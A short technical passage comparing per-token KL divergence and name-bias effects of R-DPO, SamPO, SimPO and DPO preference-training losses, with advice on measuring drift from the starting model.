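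A length term can cause drift even when training keeps the reference model. When Ferrara and colleagues ran R-DPO on the data with signatures, its KL divergence per token was 0.054, compared with 0.038 for DPO. R-DPO also did nothing to correct the bias towards particular names. On MultiPref, the figures for the smaller model were 0.035 for R-DPO, 0.044 for SamPO and 0.033 for DPO. Developers using any of these losses can measure the divergence on the trained policy's own answers. With SimPO, they need to keep a copy of the starting model for this evaluation, even though training doesn't require it.
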